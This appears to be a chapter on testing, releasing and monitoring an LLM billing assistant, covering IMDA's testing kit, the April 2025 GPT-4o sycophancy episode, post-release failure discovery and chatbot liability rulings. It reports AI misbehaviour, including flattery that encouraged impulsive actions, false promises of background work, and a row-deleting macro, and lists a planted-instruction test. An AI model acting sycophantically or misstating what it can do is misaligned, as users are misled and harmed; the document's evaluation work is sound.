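IMDA's Starter Kit, published in January 2026, is a voluntary public procedure for this kind of decision. It draws on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications. An organisation first identifies the risks that matter and sets its thresholds, then runs the tests, then judges whether the application has reached "baseline safety and reliability".

The kit covers five risks. To decide which matter, the organisation lists the common uses of its application and asks where a bad output could damage its reputation or break the law. In the kit's example of an internal medical chatbot, data leakage may be a lesser concern because only staff use the chatbot. The public uses the billing assistant, which reads account records, so its team should treat leakage as a major risk. The table applies the five risks to the billing assistant.

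| Risk | Example of an output test | Example of a component test |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Compare answers about late fees with the policy | Check which passages the retrieval step finds |
| Bias in decision making | Change only the customer's name and compare handovers | Repeat the test on the model and system prompt alone |
| Undesirable content | Insult the assistant and count offensive replies | Switch off the output filter and count again |
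| Data leakage | Ask for another customer's address in many ways | Check what the system prompt forbids |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Plant an instruction in an account note | Count how many planted instructions the input filter catches |

Output tests treat the application as a closed box and measure what customers would see. Component tests help locate the cause of a failure, but IMDA also recommends them when the outputs look fine. An assistant can retrieve an irrelevant document and still give the right refund period, perhaps because the model guessed a common figure. If the policy changes, the assistant may then give the wrong period.

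For long answers, the kit suggests splitting the reply into separate claims and calculating two scores:

precision = accurate claims in the reply / all claims in the reply

completeness = accurate claims in the reply / all claims in the expected answer

If the assistant makes five claims, four of them accurate, and the expected answer contains six claims, precision is 80% and completeness is 67%. These scores count all claims equally, but the false one could be the refund deadline, so the team would still have to grade the failure by severity.

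IMDA leaves each organisation to choose its own thresholds before testing, rather than setting a universal pass mark. Some of these thresholds should be "hard gates", where the application must have no failures on the test set. The kit's examples include illegal content and high-stakes topics such as self-harm. Developers fix each failure and test again until none remain. IMDA describes its guidance as aligned with parts of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems.

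That procedure shows that the known cases no longer fail. It gives little information about other cases, because the team used the same prompts to correct the assistant and to grade it. IMDA acknowledges that rare failures may still occur after a perfect score. Testing with prompts that nobody used while making the fixes would give better evidence.

Where no absolute limit is obvious, the organisation can compare the application with human staff, similar products, the underlying model or its own previous version. Comparing it with the previous version is convenient, but the team needs to state how much worse the new version may be. If the old version fails in 10 of 1,000 sampled conversations and the new one in 15 of another 1,000, the true change in the failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.5 percentage points to a rise of 1.5 points. Small losses can also accumulate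 if each version only has to be about as good as the last, so the team should keep a fixed limit too.

Singapore's government uses a test service called Litmus, which has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe responses. An application could therefore give 80 unsafe responses and still pass. To compensate, Litmus has a separate rule that requires investigation of even one failure in a high-stakes category.

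The kit's suggested test sizes are small for estimating failure rates. IMDA recommends at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. Even if the prompts were a random sample from real use, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 6% after 50 clean results and 1.5% after 200. A footnote in the kit mistakenly states that roughly 10,000 prompts would detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 independent prompts is 63%, and a 99.99% chance requires about 92,000 prompts.

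After the tests, the organisation compares the results with its thresholds, but IMDA warns against relying on a pass alone. An application that is 99% accurate may still fail dangerously in the other 1% of cases. Reviewers therefore read the failures, break the scores down by topic or customer group, and check whether the judge scored the answers wrongly. They may tighten a threshold, or relax one if the failures prove harmless or another safeguard contains them. The kit requires evidence and a written record for either change. This is sensible, but a team under pressure to launch can nearly always find a reason to relax a threshold, so someone outside the team should probably approve any relaxation.

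The decision to release also has to be revisited. IMDA advises repeating the tests after significant changes to the model, system prompt, features or integrations, and updating the tests when user feedback reveals a gap in them. For scheduled reviews, it suggests running a subset of the original tests. A subset could catch a large unannounced change by the model's provider, but it would miss a small one.

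### Starting with 1% of customers

A *staged release* gives the new version to a small share of customers first and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the billing company sends 1% of a month's conversations, or 10,000, to a new version. The table shows the chance that a rare failure occurs at least once, and the chance that someone notices it if staff or customers recognise one case in ten.

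| Share of traffic for a month | 1-in-10,000 failure: occurs / someone notices | 1-in-100,000 failure: occurs / someone notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% / 10% | 10% / 1% |
| 10% | over 99.9% / 63% | 63% / 10% |
| 100% | over 99.9% / over 99.9% | over 99.9% / 63% |

Noticing only one failure in ten has the same effect as running the trial on a tenth of the traffic. A month with no observed failures at the 1% stage is therefore weak evidence about rare failures. The company can strengthen that evidence as much by detecting a larger share of failures as by adding customers.

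Common failures are easier to compare, but the comparison also depends on who checks. Suppose the old version fails in 0.2% of conversations and the new one in 0.4%. In 10,000 conversations, the expected number of failures rises from 20 to 40. Reviewers who read every conversation would almost certainly recognise the increase, but the reading would take them over 300 hours. The judge from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, would flag about 218 conversations at the old rate and 235 at the new one. Such a count varies by chance by about 15 either way, so the judge would detect the doubling only about a third of the time.

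The strongest reason to release in stages is that it limits the damage from a faulty version. Suppose a new version of an assistant tells 5% of customers the wrong refund period, the company needs two days to notice, and switching back takes another day. If the assistant handles about 100,000 conversations in those three days, a full release misinforms about 5,000 customers, while a release to 1% of traffic misinforms about 50.

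The company should choose the 1% at random and keep each customer on the same version throughout a conversation. Volunteers and staff are useful early testers, but they don't ask what ordinary customers ask.

Switching back, or *rollback*, requires a working copy of the whole old configuration, including its documents and filters. Rollback doesn't help the 50 customers who already have the wrong date. To find them and give them the right date, the company needs to record which version each customer used.

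### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made its responses markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning tailored to what users wanted to hear. The responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company gave a fuller account a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

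The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

Before release, the company's offline tests, which run the model on stored prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The company also ran an *A/B test*, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

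OpenAI released the update despite a vague unease about it, because the numbers were good and the signals from users were positive. It later called this the wrong decision. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch.

A larger A/B test would not have solved the problem. If people tend to approve of flattery, testing with more users would only make that result more certain. The billing assistant could fail in the same way by promising every customer a refund, which would raise its satisfaction score until the refunds failed to arrive. A live trial therefore needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on whether customers are pleased, such as whether the promised refunds follow the policy.

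The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, then began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was reasonable in an emergency, but it also exposed every user to another new configuration.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates.

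It seems right to give expert impressions more weight after this episode, but one case can't show how much more. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't say in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out well. Blocking a release whenever a tester feels uneasy could stop most releases. When a tester raises a vague objection, the billing team could instead delay the release for a few days while someone turns the objection into a test. In OpenAI's case, a few hundred prompts in which users proposed bad ideas might have been enough to identify the problem.

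### Finding failures after release

After release, the billing team should keep reading random samples of conversations. If it reads 1,000 a month, which takes about 33 hours, and finds no serious failures, the 95% upper bound on the serious failure rate is 0.3%. With a sample that size, the team would notice a jump in the rate from 0.2% to 2%, because the expected number of failures would rise from two to 20, but it would usually miss a doubling to 0.4%.

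The team can also find more failures for the same effort by reading conversations that show signs of a problem, such as complaints, thumbs-down ratings, repeated questions and requests to speak to a person. The team should keep these conversations separate from the random sample.

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a version of this at OpenAI that doesn't need a list of known failures. OpenAI uses language models to search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, assess whether the assistant did anything to cause it, and group the problems by theme. In one case, the assistant repeatedly promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, although it couldn't do such work, and the user waited for hours. In another, it responded to an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows,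 and the problem became apparent only when the user returned to say the data was gone.

To check the method, Sheahan compared the problems it found under three models. It reproduced known differences, such as GPT-5 having a less warm tone than GPT-4o and making fewer untrue statements. More capable judges were better at finding real problems without raising false alarms in a test set that included human labels.

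Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to include a breach of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, so worsening mood is a useful but modest signal. Suppose a customer's mood worsens in 10% of billing conversations, and serious failures are twice as common in those as in the rest. Those conversations would then contain only about 18% of all serious failures. A team that read only them would find serious failures at nearly twice the rate of reading at random, but would miss the other 82%. Many customers are also upset about the bill rather than the assistant.

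Sheahan's judges found some problems that the users themselves seemed not to notice, but the search still started from conversations in which the mood had worsened, so it would miss a customer who leaves happy with a false answer. The method might miss sycophancy for the same reason, at least until the flattery has bad consequences within the same conversation.

Jake Moffatt, the customer in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), received such an answer. In November 2022, after a grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but another page on the website said that the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied for the reduced fare. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative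 admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading. This was nearly three months after the conversation, so a one-month trial could have ended before anyone at the airline knew of the failure.

Other customers may never find out that the billing assistant was wrong. If it tells someone that it is too late to claim a refund for a 12-day-old fee, when it isn't, they will probably just pay. The team can look for such cases by using ordinary code to list every conversation about a fee under 30 days old that led to no refund. Reviewers would then read a sample of those conversations alongside the account records.

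Privacy limits all of this monitoring. Like OpenAI's replays, Sheahan's method covers only users who let the company use their data. Reviewers at the billing company would see names, debts and perhaps a death in the family, so the company has good reason to restrict access and delete old logs. But if it deletes everything after 30 days, it can't investigate a complaint that arrives after three months, and the only record may be one the customer kept, like Moffatt's screenshot.

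### Turning incidents into regression tests

A *regression test* checks that a problem the team has fixed does not return. For the Moffatt case, it would contain the customer's question, the bereavement policy and a requirement that the reply not offer the reduced fare after travel. For the billing assistant, the team should also save the earlier messages, the account summary and the retrieved passages, replacing real personal details with invented ones.

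One successful run after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. An assistant that failed 20% of runs before the fix would still pass a single run 80% of the time if the fix did nothing, but it would pass 14 in a row only about 4% of the time. The team should also spread its runs over several wordings of the input.

The suite grows with every incident. With 200 incidents, five wordings of each and 14 runs per wording, each configuration change requires 14,000 runs. A judge with a specificity of 0.98 would wrongly flag up to about 280 of them, so an exact rule is preferable wherever the requirement allows one.

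### Who bears the remaining risk

The failures that get through testing and safeguards make up the *residual risk*. In Moffatt's case, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

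The ruling does not establish how much testing would have counted as reasonable care, because it mentions no evidence about testing. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany went further in a case about a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published the judgment. When asked, the chatbot wrongly said that the company's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that its source material contained no such error, and that people know AI makes mistakes.

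The court rejected all three arguments. It treated the chatbot as a technical tool and its answers as Aesthetify's own commercial conduct, so the company was responsible whether or not it had foreseen the error. The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even under a test of reasonable precautions, because prospective patients would obviously ask about the doctors' qualifications. After the complaint, the company had quickly added an instruction and a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist. The court took this as evidence that the company could have prevented the false answers before launch.

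The filter was also a crude fix, since the company had advertised real specialists among its staff and the chatbot could presumably no longer mention them. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice and left open whether a company is liable for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions, as a red-teamer might.

Later that month, a Munich regional court held Google directly liable for false statements about companies in its AI-generated search summaries (LG München I, 2026). Google said it would challenge the judgment and insisted that most summaries were accurate and the case concerned isolated errors (TechCentral, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*, 2026). A low failure rate is a good reason to release a product, but it doesn't compensate people for the failures they receive.

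A Chinese case had the opposite result. A chatbot gave a user a wrong answer, insisted on it and promised ¥100,000 if it proved wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim, and the law firm Gowling WLG reports that the judgment is now final. The lawyers Song and Wang explain that the provider had met its duty of care by using common methods to improve accuracy and by warning users about errors. The defendant was providing a generative AI service, not answering questions about its own products, so the case is a poor guide for the billing assistant.

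DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar ruling in the United States as of June. A 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation, foreseeability and shares of fault. DLA Piper suggests that courts may be moving towards effectively strict liability, where care is no defence. The Hamm judgment supports this, but the Canadian tribunal considered whether the company had taken reasonable care. A dated record of thresholds, tests and repairs could therefore help the billing company in some courts but not in others.

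The sums may be small at first. If the assistant wrongly promises 1,000 customers a month a refund of a $10 fee, honouring those promises costs $10,000 a month. But the Hamm court also ordered Aesthetify to stop making the false claims and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable repetition. A company under such an order can't rely on its assistant repeating the false claim only rarely. It would do better to have ordinary code select a fixed reply to questions on that subject, and to test that code after every change.
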